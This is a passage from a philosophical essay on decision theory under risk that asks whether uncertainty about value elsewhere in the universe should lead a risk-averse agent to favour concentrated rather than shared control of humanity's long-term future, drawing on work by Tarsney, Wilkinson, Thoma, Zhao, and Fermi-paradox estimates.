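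More cautious agents need a wider background before they switch to C. With r(p) = p³, the agent evaluates each option as if she would get the worst of three draws from it, and she switches when b is about 87. With r(p) = p⁴, she assumes the worst of four draws and switches when b is about 104. These thresholds are calculated for the stipulated values of C and P and do not appear in any of the papers on background risk.

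Thick tails matter much less here than for dominance. A normal background never makes C dominate P, but the agent with r(p) = p² still switches to C once the background's standard deviation is above about 64. She would switch even if background value were certain to lie between −106 and 106, with every value in that range equally likely. Mu and colleagues find a similar gap for cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. With the parameters Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated, an agent accepts various small favourable bets under much less background risk than dominance requires.

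### A lifetime of gambles

Philosophers have mostly discussed a different source of background uncertainty, the agent's own other decisions. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) begins with a story about the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused the bet but said he would accept a hundred like it.

An REU agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money has the same pattern of preferences as the colleague. She values a single bet at −$25 and refuses it, but she accepts any series of three or more. This seems to support Buchak's theory, since expected utility theory has trouble explaining both of the colleague's answers.

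Thoma argues that the success is an illusion. Hardly anyone is offered a hundred gambles at once, but everyone faces hundreds of small gambles over time. Suppose cycling to work always takes the same time, while the train may arrive early or late. Suppose also that the stakes match those of Samuelson's bet. An REU agent who plans two trips at a time will cycle on both days. If she plans three at a time, she will take the train every day, although nothing about the trips has changed.

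Many decision theorists hold that it is rational for an agent to consider a choice in isolation only if doing so gives roughly the answer she would reach by considering everything relevant. For an agent who plans ahead, everything relevant includes all the risky choices of her life. Thoma also assumes resolute choice, the rule that an agent should pick the best plan for the whole sequence of choices and then stick to it. Under these assumptions, an REU agent treats small gambles approximately as an expected utility maximizer would, so Buchak's theory can't justify the everyday caution it was meant to explain.

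A defender of the theory could say that agents may frame their choices as narrowly as they like. Thoma replies that the theory would then permit almost any pattern of choices, depending on how the agent frames them. The risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk, and it would give the agent little guidance.

Zhao uses similar reasoning in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* to argue more broadly that even moderately risk-averse people should nearly always choose the option with the highest expected moral value. In one example, which has the same proportions as C and P, a deadly disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other will certainly save 400.

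Zhao grants that playing safe seems permissible if we consider the case alone. But disease agencies around the world face many such decisions. Over 100 independent cases, always taking the risky response has only about a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always playing safe. Zhao argues that all but extraordinarily risk-averse agents would prefer the risky policy, provided the series is long enough, the results are independent and no single decision outweighs the rest.

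Zhao offers two principles to justify following the policy in a single case. One is resolute choice, applied to the decisions of a lifetime. The other is a version of rule consequentialism, on which each person should follow the rule that it would be best for everyone to follow. Without such a principle, an agent could agree that the risky policy is better and still choose the safe option today.

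### Wilkinson's theorems

Wilkinson makes the mathematics behind these arguments more precise and uses it to show where they fail. Two of his theorems concern an agent who chooses only once between options L and M, where L has the higher expected value, and then faces a long series of other gambles, N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on. The results of those gambles add to the result of her first choice.

- **Theorem 3 (expected utility).** Take any increasing utility function whose absolute risk aversion is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. If the series is long enough, L followed by the series has higher expected utility than M followed by the same series.
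- **Theorem 4 (REU).** The same is true of risk-weighted expected utility for any continuous risk function.

Absolute risk aversion measures how sharply a utility function bends at a given level of value, relative to its slope there. Both theorems also require the variance of each later gamble to be above zero and below some common limit.

These conditions need tightening. If the later gambles shrink quickly enough, even an endless series of them adds only a little uncertainty, which may never change the agent's choice. Theorem 3 also needs Zhao's exclusion of extraordinary risk aversion, which rules out utility that falls exponentially or faster as outcomes get worse. For example, an agent with the utility function −exp(−tv) − exp(−2tv) has strictly decreasing absolute risk aversion, but if each of the function's two terms ranks M above L, the agent prefers M however many independent gambles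 follow.

Wilkinson says that both theorems reflect a more general tendency of background uncertainty to produce stochastic dominance. But the connection is loose. A finite series of ordinary gambles has a worst possible total, so, like any bounded background, it cannot make C dominate P. However long the series is, some agent is cautious enough to choose P. With a Laplace background, however, every agent who respects dominance must have switched to C by the time b reaches 121.6.

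Wilkinson considers a donor who repeatedly chooses between one certain cure for blindness and a one-in-100 chance of 101 cures. With a square-root utility function, she prefers the gamble once the choice is repeated at least 2,541 times. With a logarithmic function, she needs about 5,060 repetitions. Wilkinson's figures for REU agents are far lower, at 11 repetitions if r(p) = p² and 55 if r(p) = p⁴.

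The two REU figures do not follow from Buchak's formula. Eleven donations to the riskier charity have about a 10% chance of curing anyone. Squaring that probability gives about 1%, so their REU is about 1.1, compared with 11 for the safe charity. By the penalty formula above, an agent with r(p) = p² switches after about 321,000 repetitions, and one with r(p) = p⁴ switches after about 1.07 million.

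The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case against the long-run arguments. Nobody makes 321,000 such donations, so a moderately risk-averse REU agent could prefer the safe charity all her life. REU agents need so many repetitions because their risk penalty, as a share of the total, shrinks slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of gambles. For the square-root utility function, the penalty shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to one over the number of gambles.

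### Ties and extreme caution

Even with unlimited repetition, the theorems don't apply to options with equal expected values. Wilkinson compares a certain gain of 1 with an even chance of 2 or nothing. An agent with a concave utility function prefers the certain gain however often she faces the choice, and so does an REU agent with a convex risk function.

The same is true of shared control if it is exactly as good on average as concentrated control. If P were worth 50, an agent with r(p) = p² would still prefer it, because the extra penalty on C never quite reaches zero. This is consistent with the theorem by Pomatto and colleagues that noise favours the lower-variance option when two options have equal expected values. But the REU agent's preference becomes very weak as the background widens. When b is 1,000, she would give up only about 0.6 units of expected value to avoid the risk in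 C, compared with 25 units with no background.

Wilkinson's next exception is for very risk-averse agents. For any two options that a risk-averse theory could rank differently from expected value, and any finite number of repetitions, some agent is risk-averse enough that the repetitions do not change her ranking. Theorem 4 does apply to very steep risk functions if they are continuous, but agreement with expected value may require far more repetitions than anyone could face. The theorem does not apply to an agent who considers only the worst possible outcome, because her risk function jumps from 0 to 1 at probability 1.

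### Constant absolute risk aversion

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion has the utility function −exp(−tv), where a larger t means greater caution. She makes the same choice about a bet however many times it is repeated. How much she has already won or lost doesn't affect her willingness to take it.

Independent background value doesn't change her ranking either while her expected utilities are finite, because it acts only as a multiplier. If X is the local payoff and W the background, her expected utility is

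−E[exp(−t(X + W))] = −E[exp(−tX)] × E[exp(−tW)].

The second factor is the same for C and P. She prefers P if t is above 1/121.6 (about 0.0082) and C if t is below it.

Mu and colleagues reconcile such preferences with dominance by noting that the multiplier can be infinite. For a Laplace background with scale b, it is 1/(1 − b²t²) when t is below 1/b, and infinite otherwise. For an agent with t = 0.009, the multiplier grows as the background widens and becomes infinite once b reaches about 111.

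- **When b = 100**, the multiplier is about 5.3. Her expected utility is about −3.67 under P and −3.70 under C, so she prefers P.
- **When b is between about 111.1 and 121.6**, her expected utility is minus infinity under both options, and C does not yet dominate. Neither expected utility nor dominance tells her what to choose.
- **When b is 121.6 or more**, her expected utility is still minus infinity under both options, but C now dominates P.

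An exponential agent has finite expected utility only if t is below 1/b. Once b reaches 121.6, any agent who meets this condition has a t below 1/121.6, which is low enough that she prefers C even without any background. So no exponential agent with finite expected utility prefers P at any width where C dominates P.

Considering only risk-averse expected utility maximizers would not lower the dominance threshold for a Laplace background. For any b below 121.6, an exponential agent with t between 1/121.6 and 1/b has finite expected utility and prefers P.

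The reconciliation depends on infinite expected utilities, which some readers may find unsatisfying. Economists often avoid them by considering only utility functions that are bounded or grow no faster than some polynomial. Pomatto and colleagues point out that no observed choice could refute this assumption, because for any utility function and any finite range of outcomes, another function matches the first within that range and satisfies the assumption outside it. If an agent's utility is exponential over every total she can imagine and levels off beyond that, her expected utility is finite for every b, and she must prefer C once C dominates P.

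A further theorem by Pomatto and colleagues explains why the exponential agent must either give some gambles infinite value or change her mind. Suppose an agent values every gamble whose moments (its average, its average square and so on) are all finite at some definite sure amount. Suppose she also respects dominance, values a sure unit at one, and values two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. The theorem shows that she must then value each gamble at its expected value. A risk-averse agent therefore cannot assess independent gambles separately, respect dominance and put a finite value on every such gamble.

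### One decision with enormous stakes

High stakes are the most important exception for control of the future. Wilkinson shows that for any finite series of later gambles, the stakes of the first choice can be so high that a moderately risk-averse agent still plays safe. This holds for expected utility with a square-root function and for REU with r(p) = p². His examples of rare, momentous decisions include Harry Truman's about whether to use nuclear weapons against Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Norman Borlaug's to research new breeds of wheat.

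Thoma thinks a theory offers no real alternative to the orthodox one if the two give roughly the same advice about small-stakes gambles. Wilkinson disagrees, particularly about moral decisions, because the theories could still differ when the stakes are highest, which is when having the right theory matters most.

Zhao also accepts the exception. The argument for maximizing expected moral value assumes that no one decision has far higher stakes than all the others. Zhao gives an example that breaks this assumption. Someone whose other decisions are ordinary must choose between saving 400,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million people or nobody. These are again the proportions of C and P. So when the stakes are large enough, a risk-averse person may refuse the same gamble that Zhao tells disease agencies to accept as a policy.

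A lifetime of other decisions can create enough uncertainty for a risk-averse agent to accept a gamble with small stakes, but far too little for one with very large stakes. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent with r(p) = p² will face 10,000 later gambles, each with an even chance of saving two lives or none. The total number of lives saved is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 100. With that much uncertainty, she would accept a gamble shaped like C if its good outcome saves up to about 155 lives. If the good outcome were a million times larger, she would need a standard deviation a million times larger. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of gambles, so she would have to face a trillion times as many.

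Humanity will make an enormous number of decisions after it settles who is in control, but most of them belong to the long-term future that C and P describe, so they are part of the local payoff. They are also not independent of the first choice. Zhao notes that if a single coin toss settled a hundred of Samuelson's bets, the series would be one large bet, with an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000. Nobody who refused the small bet would accept the large one. A sole ruler's values resemble that single toss, because they would make all the ruler's decisions better or all of them worse.

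Zhao's appeal to rules that everyone should follow has a similar limit. It works for disease agencies because many of them face comparable choices with independent results. It extends to control of humanity's future only if many civilisations face the same choice about their own futures.

Wilkinson's last exception may apply here too. Some philosophers reject resolute choice in favour of sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts her later choices and picks the best option given that prediction. Such an agent must assess her final decision by itself, since no further gambles will follow it. People who hand all power to a sole ruler may be making their last important decision.

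The long-run arguments therefore do little to show that a risk-averse agent should choose C. Tarsney's argument from background value avoids their main difficulties. It relies on uncertainty about distant galaxies, which exists whether or not the agent has more decisions to make, so she needs no lifelong plan or rule for following one. A ruler's character also doesn't affect what happens in places that nobody from Earth will ever reach.

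The size of the stakes still matters. With a Laplace background, the agent with r(p) = p² switches to C only if b is more than about half the value of the best future a sole ruler could bring about, while dominance requires b to be about 1.2 times that value. The agent's other decisions cannot provide that much uncertainty when the choice concerns the whole long-term future, so nearly all of it would have to come from the rest of the universe.

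## Is our uncertainty about the rest of the universe wide enough?

Tarsney estimates that the middle half of our probability distribution for the total value of the universe spans at least a billion lives, and perhaps far more. A "life" here is the value of saving a typical happy human life. This span is wide enough for most choices. Suppose a donor can fund either a risky project, which is equally likely to save 100 people or nobody, or a safe one that will save 40. These payoffs have the same proportions as C and P, so with a Laplace background the risky project dominates once b is above about 122 lives. A Laplace distribution whose middle half spans a billion lives has a b of about 720 million, nearly six million times that threshold.

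The stakes are much higher when the choice concerns the whole future of Earth-originating life. Tarsney cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that our civilisation might eventually support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If the best future under a sole ruler is worth that much, C dominates P only when b is at least about 1.2 × 10⁵² lives. A b of 720 million lives is too small by a factor of more than 10⁴³. With a background that narrow, a risk-averse agent compares C and P almost as if only Earth's future existed.

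Tarsney's conclusion is about ordinary choices, so this does not contradict him. He does discuss one choice with astronomical stakes, between saving 100 lives for certain and lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. He finds that lowering the probability probably dominates if the middle half of the background is much wider than 10¹¹ lives. A background this narrow is enough because the safe option is worth only 100 lives. In the choice between C and P, the safe option is worth 40% of an astronomical amount, so the background has to be wide compared with that.

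### Three arguments for large tails

Dominance requires thick tails as well as a wide spread, and Tarsney gives three arguments that our uncertainty has them.

One argument for tails at least as thick as exponential is that we cannot distinguish between neighbouring hypotheses about the universe's total value. If the tails were thinner, then far enough out an agent would have to consider one total vastly more probable than another that was only one unit worse. For example, she might have to be confident that a universe worth −18,946,867,974,834 lives is far more likely than one worth a single life less, which nothing in her evidence could justify.

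This argument is convincing for differences of one life, but C and P differ by far more. With a b of 720 million, the probabilities of neighbouring one-life intervals differ by only about one part in 720 million, which is consistent with Tarsney's point. Over a distance of 10⁵² lives, these differences compound to a factor of about e raised to the power 10⁴³. To support C, the argument has to apply to intervals as wide as the difference at stake. It plausibly does far out in the tails, where nobody has much reason to think that a universe as bad as a million ruined futures is more likely than one as bad as a million and one. It is less plausible near zero, because the hypothesis that nobody else exists is very different from the hypothesis that a few others do.

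Tarsney's next argument starts from the size of the universe. If space has the simplest topology, it is finite only if it curves back on itself, as the surface of a sphere does. The flatter such a universe is, the larger it must be. The "astronomer's prior", which Tarsney takes from cosmologists, treats every value of the curvature parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely, given that the universe is finite. Volume is proportional to the curvature parameter raised to the power −3/2, so the probability that the universe is larger than V is proportional to V raised to the power −2/3. Multiplying V by 1,000 therefore divides that probability by only 100, a much slower decline than an exponential tail would give.

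Observations have ruled out small universes but cannot rule out large ones. Tarsney reports a lower bound, with 99% confidence, of 251 Hubble volumes, or about 7.7 times the size of the observable universe. (A Hubble volume is a sphere whose radius is the speed of light divided by the present rate of cosmic expansion.) If we rule out every size below that bound and keep the astronomer's prior above it, the median size is about 710 Hubble volumes, or 22 times the size of the observable universe, and there is a 1% chance that the universe is more than 7,700 times the size of the observable part.

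*How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?* uses different data and finds that 95% of the models that fit are either open, and so infinite, or closed and large enough to hold more than 21 regions the size of our observable universe. It also calculates that, unless the universe proves to be open, measurements could never establish a lower limit above about 100,000 such regions. Some models of the early universe imply much larger sizes.

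Inferring a heavy-tailed distribution of value from a heavy-tailed distribution of size requires two further assumptions. The number of beings per galaxy must not fall sharply as the universe gets larger, and their average welfare must have some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. Tarsney considers both assumptions safe. C depends on the possibility of negative welfare, because if an agent were certain that life elsewhere is worth living on the whole, her background value would have a lower limit and C could not dominate.

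The size of space matters so much here because the number of galaxies has no known upper limit, while the other quantities are limited. In the 2019 version of his paper, Tarsney multiplies the number of galaxies by the number of stars in each, the number of populations per star, the number of generations they last and the number of individuals in a generation. Populations could be very large or long-lived, but the speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can expand, and the eventual heat death of the universe limits how long it can last.

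The last argument is about uncertainty over which distribution to use. An agent who is unsure should take a weighted average of the candidates. Far enough into the tail, nearly all of the average's probability comes from the candidate with the heaviest tail. Any positive credence in a heavy-tailed distribution therefore gives her large tails.

That is correct, but it doesn't widen the rest of the distribution. Suppose an agent gives 99% of her credence to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and 1% to a Laplace distribution with a scale parameter of 1,000. Her background has exponential tails, but P has about a 97% chance of bringing the total to at least 20, while C has only about a 51% chance. Tarsney also treats tails and spread as separate requirements, and he considers a wide spread easier to defend, which is true for ordinary choices.

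### What could make the spread as wide as the stakes?

The background includes the history of life on Earth. Tarsney cites an estimate that about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and suggests that more than 10²¹ vertebrates have. We don't know whether their lives were good or bad on average. But even if every vertebrate counted as much as a human, 10²¹ lives would be less than one part in 10³⁰ of the stakes.

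The argument for C therefore does not apply to an agent who cares only about Earth-originating life. Tarsney argues that people with narrow concerns, such as the welfare of one village, still have enough background uncertainty to constrain most of their ordinary choices. But when the choice is about the entire future of Earth-originating life, that future is the local payoff, and only the past remains in the background. The past is far too small to provide enough uncertainty.

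Planets with animals but no civilisation would not add enough either. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that the observable universe contains about 6 × 10²² stars. If each star had a planet with as many vertebrates over its history as Earth has had, the total would be about 6 × 10⁴³ lives, which is more than 100 million times smaller than 10⁵². Unless the universe is enormously larger than the part we can observe, only other civilisations on roughly the scale ours might reach could make the background wide enough.

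*A Map of the Universe* calculates that the accelerating expansion of space already prevents any signal or rocket we send from reaching galaxies with a redshift above 1.69. Our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, roughly a thirtieth of the number in the observable universe. The whole universe is probably at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, in which case we can reach at most about 1/230 of it. If it spans 710 Hubble volumes, we can reach about 1/650. If others make comparable use of the remaining space, the background contains the equivalent of hundreds of futures like ours.

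Some risk-averse agents would switch to C with far fewer civilisations. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² is certain that exactly one other civilisation exists and that its future is independently worth 100 or 0, with equal probability. She scores P at 65 and C at 62.5, so she still prefers shared control. With two such civilisations, she scores P at 102.5 and C at about 103.1, so she switches. No fixed number of civilisations would make C dominate P, because the background value would still be bounded, but for a moderately cautious agent like her, the result depends mainly on whether other civilisations exist.

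### How common are other civilisations?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of anyone else in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate how many civilisations we should expect, multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

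"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simple example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. The chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because several factors may be low at once.

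Sandberg and colleagues apply this reasoning to the real equation in two ways. When they randomly combine published estimates, they get a 30% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. When they use their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, the figures are 52% and 38%. In this second calculation, the average number of civilisations per galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Most of the uncertainty is about how easily life begins, which they represent with a distribution centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

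"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then takes into account that we have detected no other civilisations. Depending on the evidence used, the probability that we are alone rises to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The absence of signals from nearby stars hardly changes the result. The highest figures come from assuming that if there were another civilisation in the galaxy, it would have settled our part of it by now.

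These are probabilities for the observable universe, and background value could lie beyond it. But a somewhat larger universe would only slightly lower the chance that we are alone. With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in size lowers the 38% by less than one percentage point. By this rough calculation, even in a universe 100,000 times the size of the observable part, the chance that we are alone would be about 34%. Only a vastly larger universe, such as some models of the early universe imply, would make it nearly certain that we are not alone.

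Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) reach a very different conclusion in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* by asking why humanity appeared so early. In their model, life must pass through several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing n hard steps by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Advanced life is therefore much more likely to appear on planets that stay habitable for a very long time, and most of that time is still to come. By their calculation, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

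Hanson and colleagues argue that we appeared early because civilisations like ours have a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before grabby civilisations filled it. The model has three parameters. The first is the number of hard steps, which they estimate from the timing of events in Earth's history, with a middle value of six. The second is how often grabby civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating our date as typical of the dates when such civilisations appear. The third is how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues infer that expansion is fast because we see no grabby civilisations. If expansion is fast, any that were close enough for us to see would probably have reached us already.

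With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that the observable universe contains about 170 billion bright galaxies, so a region that size would have room for between several thousand and nearly two million grabby civilisations.

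How much weight this deserves depends on whether we appeared early enough to need an explanation. We may not be early if planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, for example because of flares or the loss of their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this argument assumes advanced life can arise only along paths much like Earth's, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. The dispute remains open, so an agent should probably give some credence to each side.

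Our failure to see any expanding civilisations is only limited evidence that none exist. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) distinguishes the places and times from which an expanding civilisation would now be visible to us from those where it would have started early and close enough to have already filled our galaxy. A civilisation that arose outside both regions could be large and still unseen.

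More recently, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that the evidence counts against civilisations that conspicuously use the energy of whole galaxies, but argues that machines could spread without being noticed. If so, surveys of distant galaxies are weaker evidence about whether we are alone, and the probability that we are alone should stay closer to its starting value. Such machines would add to the background only if they, or the beings they served, had lives that mattered morally.

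### What if there is nothing elsewhere?

On these estimates, an agent may reasonably assign a substantial probability, q, to there being no value elsewhere. Her background distribution then has a spike at 0, with the remaining 1 − q spread over whatever other civilisations might contribute. Uncertainty about the value of life's history on Earth widens the spike slightly, but the effect is negligible compared with the stakes. Tarsney's theorems do not cover this case because he represents the background with a continuous curve.

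The spike prevents dominance because it makes P more likely than C to bring the total to at least 20. If the rest of the universe is empty, P is certain to reach that level and C has only an even chance. If it is not empty and the background distribution is extremely wide, P and C have almost the same chance. P's overall chance is therefore higher by about q/2, and widening the rest of the distribution cannot remove that difference.

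If q is very small, dominance may still be possible at an intermediate width. With a Laplace distribution for the non-empty cases, C's lead at levels just above 0 peaks at about 0.85 percentage points, when b is about 270. If q is above about 1.7%, the spike cancels even that lead, which blocks dominance at every b. A smaller q also blocks dominance once b is large enough, because C's lead shrinks towards zero while the spike stays the same size. Sandberg and colleagues' estimates of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe are all well above 1.7%.

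An agent who rejects C can therefore respect the dominance principle, but she still needs a theory of risk that favours P. The REU agent with r(p) = p² scores each option by the average value of the worse of two draws of the universe. When the non-empty part of the background is very wide, there are two cases.

- **Both draws are empty.** This has probability q². The agent scores C at 25 and P at 40, as she would with no background. C is behind by 15.
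- **At least one draw is not empty.** This has probability 1 − q². The background nearly always determines which draw is worse, so C adds its expected value of 50 and P adds 40. C is ahead by 10.

The REU of C minus the REU of P is therefore

(1 − q²) × 10 + q² × (−15) = 10 − 25q².

C scores higher if q² is below 0.4, so q must be below about 0.63. The risk in C matters only when both draws land in the spike, so the agent can think the universe is more likely than not to be empty and still choose concentrated control. If q is 0.6, for example, both draws are empty only 36% of the time.

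The table shows the results of this formula when q is set to Sandberg and colleagues' estimates of the probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

| Evidence taken into account | Probability that we are alone | C's lead over P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 6.4 |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars studied | 39% | 6.2 |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 42% | 5.6 |
| No galaxy-spanning civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 54% | 2.7 |
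| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 85% | −8.1 |

Only the last row favours shared control, and even a modest credence in the grabby model could reverse that result. If the model is right, q is close to zero, so an agent who would otherwise accept the 85% figure needs to give the model a probability of only about 26% to bring q down to 0.63. But many civilisations might exist without ever expanding. They would hardly widen the background compared with a future worth 10⁵² lives, so for this purpose q should also include much of the probability that the only other civilisations are of this kind.

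Greater caution does not always lower the threshold. Suppose that very good and very bad backgrounds are equally likely when the universe is not empty. With r(p) = p³, C scores higher if q is below about 0.52. The threshold falls to about 0.51 with r(p) = p⁴ but rises to about 0.70 with r(p) = p¹⁰. An agent with r(p) = p¹⁰ judges an option by the worst of ten draws, and at least one of the ten will probably be a universe that is terrible for reasons unrelated to who rules here.

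So far the calculation has used the same values of C and P whether or not anyone else exists. Hanson and colleagues' grabby model suggests that this is wrong. If we are alone, our descendants could reach about a thirtieth of the observable universe, or roughly six billion bright galaxies. If the model is right, our civilisation might reach between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before it met its neighbours. The stakes would then be about 200 to 60,000 times smaller in a crowded universe than in an otherwise empty one.

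This makes the threshold stricter. When both draws are crowded, the choice between C and P hardly affects the score. When exactly one draw is empty, it is the worse of the two about half the time, again assuming that good and bad backgrounds are equally likely. C's advantage of 10 counts in only that half of the cases, which adds about 10q(1 − q) to its score. The cases in which both draws are empty still subtract 15q². C therefore scores higher only if q is below about 0.40. At that threshold, the estimates of 42% and 54% would favour shared control along with the 85% figure, while those of 38% and 39% would narrowly favour C.

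## What if value elsewhere is correlated, bounded, non-additive or infinite?

If a crowded universe leaves our descendants less room, the stakes here depend on what exists elsewhere. Tarsney rules out this link in his theorems by defining background value as independent of both the agent's choice and her local payoff. He also assumes that background value and local payoff add up to the value of the world. Dropping these assumptions can strengthen or weaken the case for C, depending on which one fails and how.

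### One unknown fact that decides both

Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either +10,000 or −10,000, with equal probability, and the agent has the risk function r(p) = p². Suppose also that a single unknown fact determines both that value and how good a sole ruler would be here. None of the papers on background uncertainty works through this case.

| Option | Total if the background is good | Total if the background is bad | REU |
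|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10,040 | −9,960 | −4,960 |
| C, with a good ruler exactly when the background is good | 10,100 | −10,000 | −4,975 |
| C, with a good ruler exactly when the background is bad | 10,000 | −9,900 | −4,925 |

If good rulers coincide with good backgrounds, P leads by 15, the same margin as with no background, but if they coincide with bad backgrounds, C leads by 35.

With r(p) = p², the worse of two equally likely totals gets three quarters of the weight and the better one gets a quarter. The background is so much larger than the local payoffs that it alone determines which total is worse. C therefore contributes three quarters of what the ruler achieves when the background is bad, plus a quarter of what the ruler achieves when it is good. If good rulers come with good backgrounds, C contributes ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 100 = 25. If good rulers come with bad backgrounds, C contributes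 ¾ × 100 + ¼ × 0 = 75. P contributes 40 in both cases.

If the ruler's quality is independent of the background, and the background varies smoothly over a wide range, a good ruler is as likely in the worse half of universes as in the better half. C then contributes 50 and leads P by 10, which is the gap in expected value. This result depends on the smooth variation. If the background could only be +10,000 or −10,000, P would lead by 2.5 even with an independent ruler, because two draws of the universe would have the same background half the time, and the ruler's quality would then determine which draw was worse.

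Real correlations would be weaker than these extremes. Let g be the probability of a good ruler if the background falls in its better half, and 1 − g the probability if it falls in its worse half. With a wide, smooth background, C's lead over P is 35 − 50g, so P leads only if g is above 0.7. This threshold is lower for more cautious agents. It is about 0.63 with r(p) = p³ and approaches 0.6 as caution increases.

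Dominance fails more easily. If g is above 0.6, a sole ruler in a bad universe has an expected value below 40. C then gives a worse chance than P of avoiding some very low totals, and widening the background doesn't change this. If g is below 0.4, C gives a worse chance than P of reaching some high totals once the background is wide enough. So even a moderate correlation in either direction means the dominance argument no longer applies to a risk-averse agent, although she may still prefer C on her own theory of risk.

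### How plausible is the correlation?

Several things could push rulers here and civilisations elsewhere in the same direction. Perhaps great power corrupts any evolved creature that holds it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill raise the possibility that truth-seeking deliberation leads societies to converge on the correct values. If that is true of humans, it may also be true of other civilisations.

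Uncertainty about morality can have the same effect. Suppose a prospective ruler would fill the galaxy with simple pleasures, and many civilisations elsewhere have already done so. The ruler's future and what exists elsewhere would then both be good if pleasure is most of what matters, and both disappointing if it matters little.

Such links matter more when there are many civilisations, because each one's own good or bad luck largely averages out and the background depends more on the facts that all civilisations share. Suppose there are 10,000 other civilisations, each worth +100 or −100. If some shared fact is favourable, each has a 60% chance of turning out well, and otherwise each has a 40% chance. The expected total is +200,000 if the shared fact is favourable and −200,000 if it is not, while independent luck adds a standard deviation of only about 9,800. We could then infer almost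 perfectly from whether the background is good or bad whether the shared fact is favourable.

The case for C depends on how strongly that fact affects one ruler. If a ruler here also has a 60% chance of being good when the fact is favourable and a 40% chance otherwise, g is about 0.6. The agent with r(p) = p² still chooses C, with a lead of about 5 instead of 10, but C no longer dominates. She would choose P only if the shared fact moved the ruler's chance of being good from below 30% to above 70%. That is a large effect for a fact about powerful agents in general, since so much depends on who happens to take power and how.

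The same facts might also affect a compromise among many parties. For example, shared control may go badly if deliberation doesn't improve anyone's values. Suppose P is worth 40 + d in a good universe and 40 − d in a bad one. The agent with r(p) = p² then values it at 40 − d/2. Even if a sole ruler succeeds exactly when the background is good, the agent still prefers P only if d is below 30. A defender of P who relies on correlation therefore has to argue that shared control protects against whatever makes powerful agents go wrong.

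If the correlation ran the other way, C would be a kind of insurance, because good rulers would be more likely in universes where things go badly elsewhere. Uncertainty about whether the correct values are peculiarly human could produce this correlation. If they are, a human ruler might do well while most other civilisations pursue worthless goals. If most other civilisations hold the correct values and humans don't, things go well elsewhere but badly under a human ruler. This is coherent, but it seems less plausible than the view that whatever makes powerful agents go wrong elsewhere also threatens to make them go wrong here.

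Some shared uncertainty concerns how much is at stake without favouring either option. Perhaps the kinds of minds that would fill the future, here and elsewhere, are not conscious, and nothing they do or undergo has value. If the probability of this is one half, C's lead with a wide and otherwise independent background falls from 10 to 5, but C stays ahead because the payoffs of C and P shrink together.

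An agent's own choice may also be evidence about choices elsewhere. Under evidential decision theory, she should weigh what her act indicates as well as what it would cause, which is all that matters under causal decision theory. If similar agents on distant planets face similar choices, an evidential agent who chooses C should expect more of them to choose it too, so the background is no longer independent of her option. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral choices, given plausible empirical assumptions. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should follow the evidential one, even if she finds the causal one considerably more likely. If both arguments succeed, they support C without relying on Tarsney's theorems.

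### Ceilings on value

So far the local payoffs have counted in full, however good the world already is, but some people think value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain the appeal of this view with a choice between a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, the gamble is far better, which many people find hard to believe.

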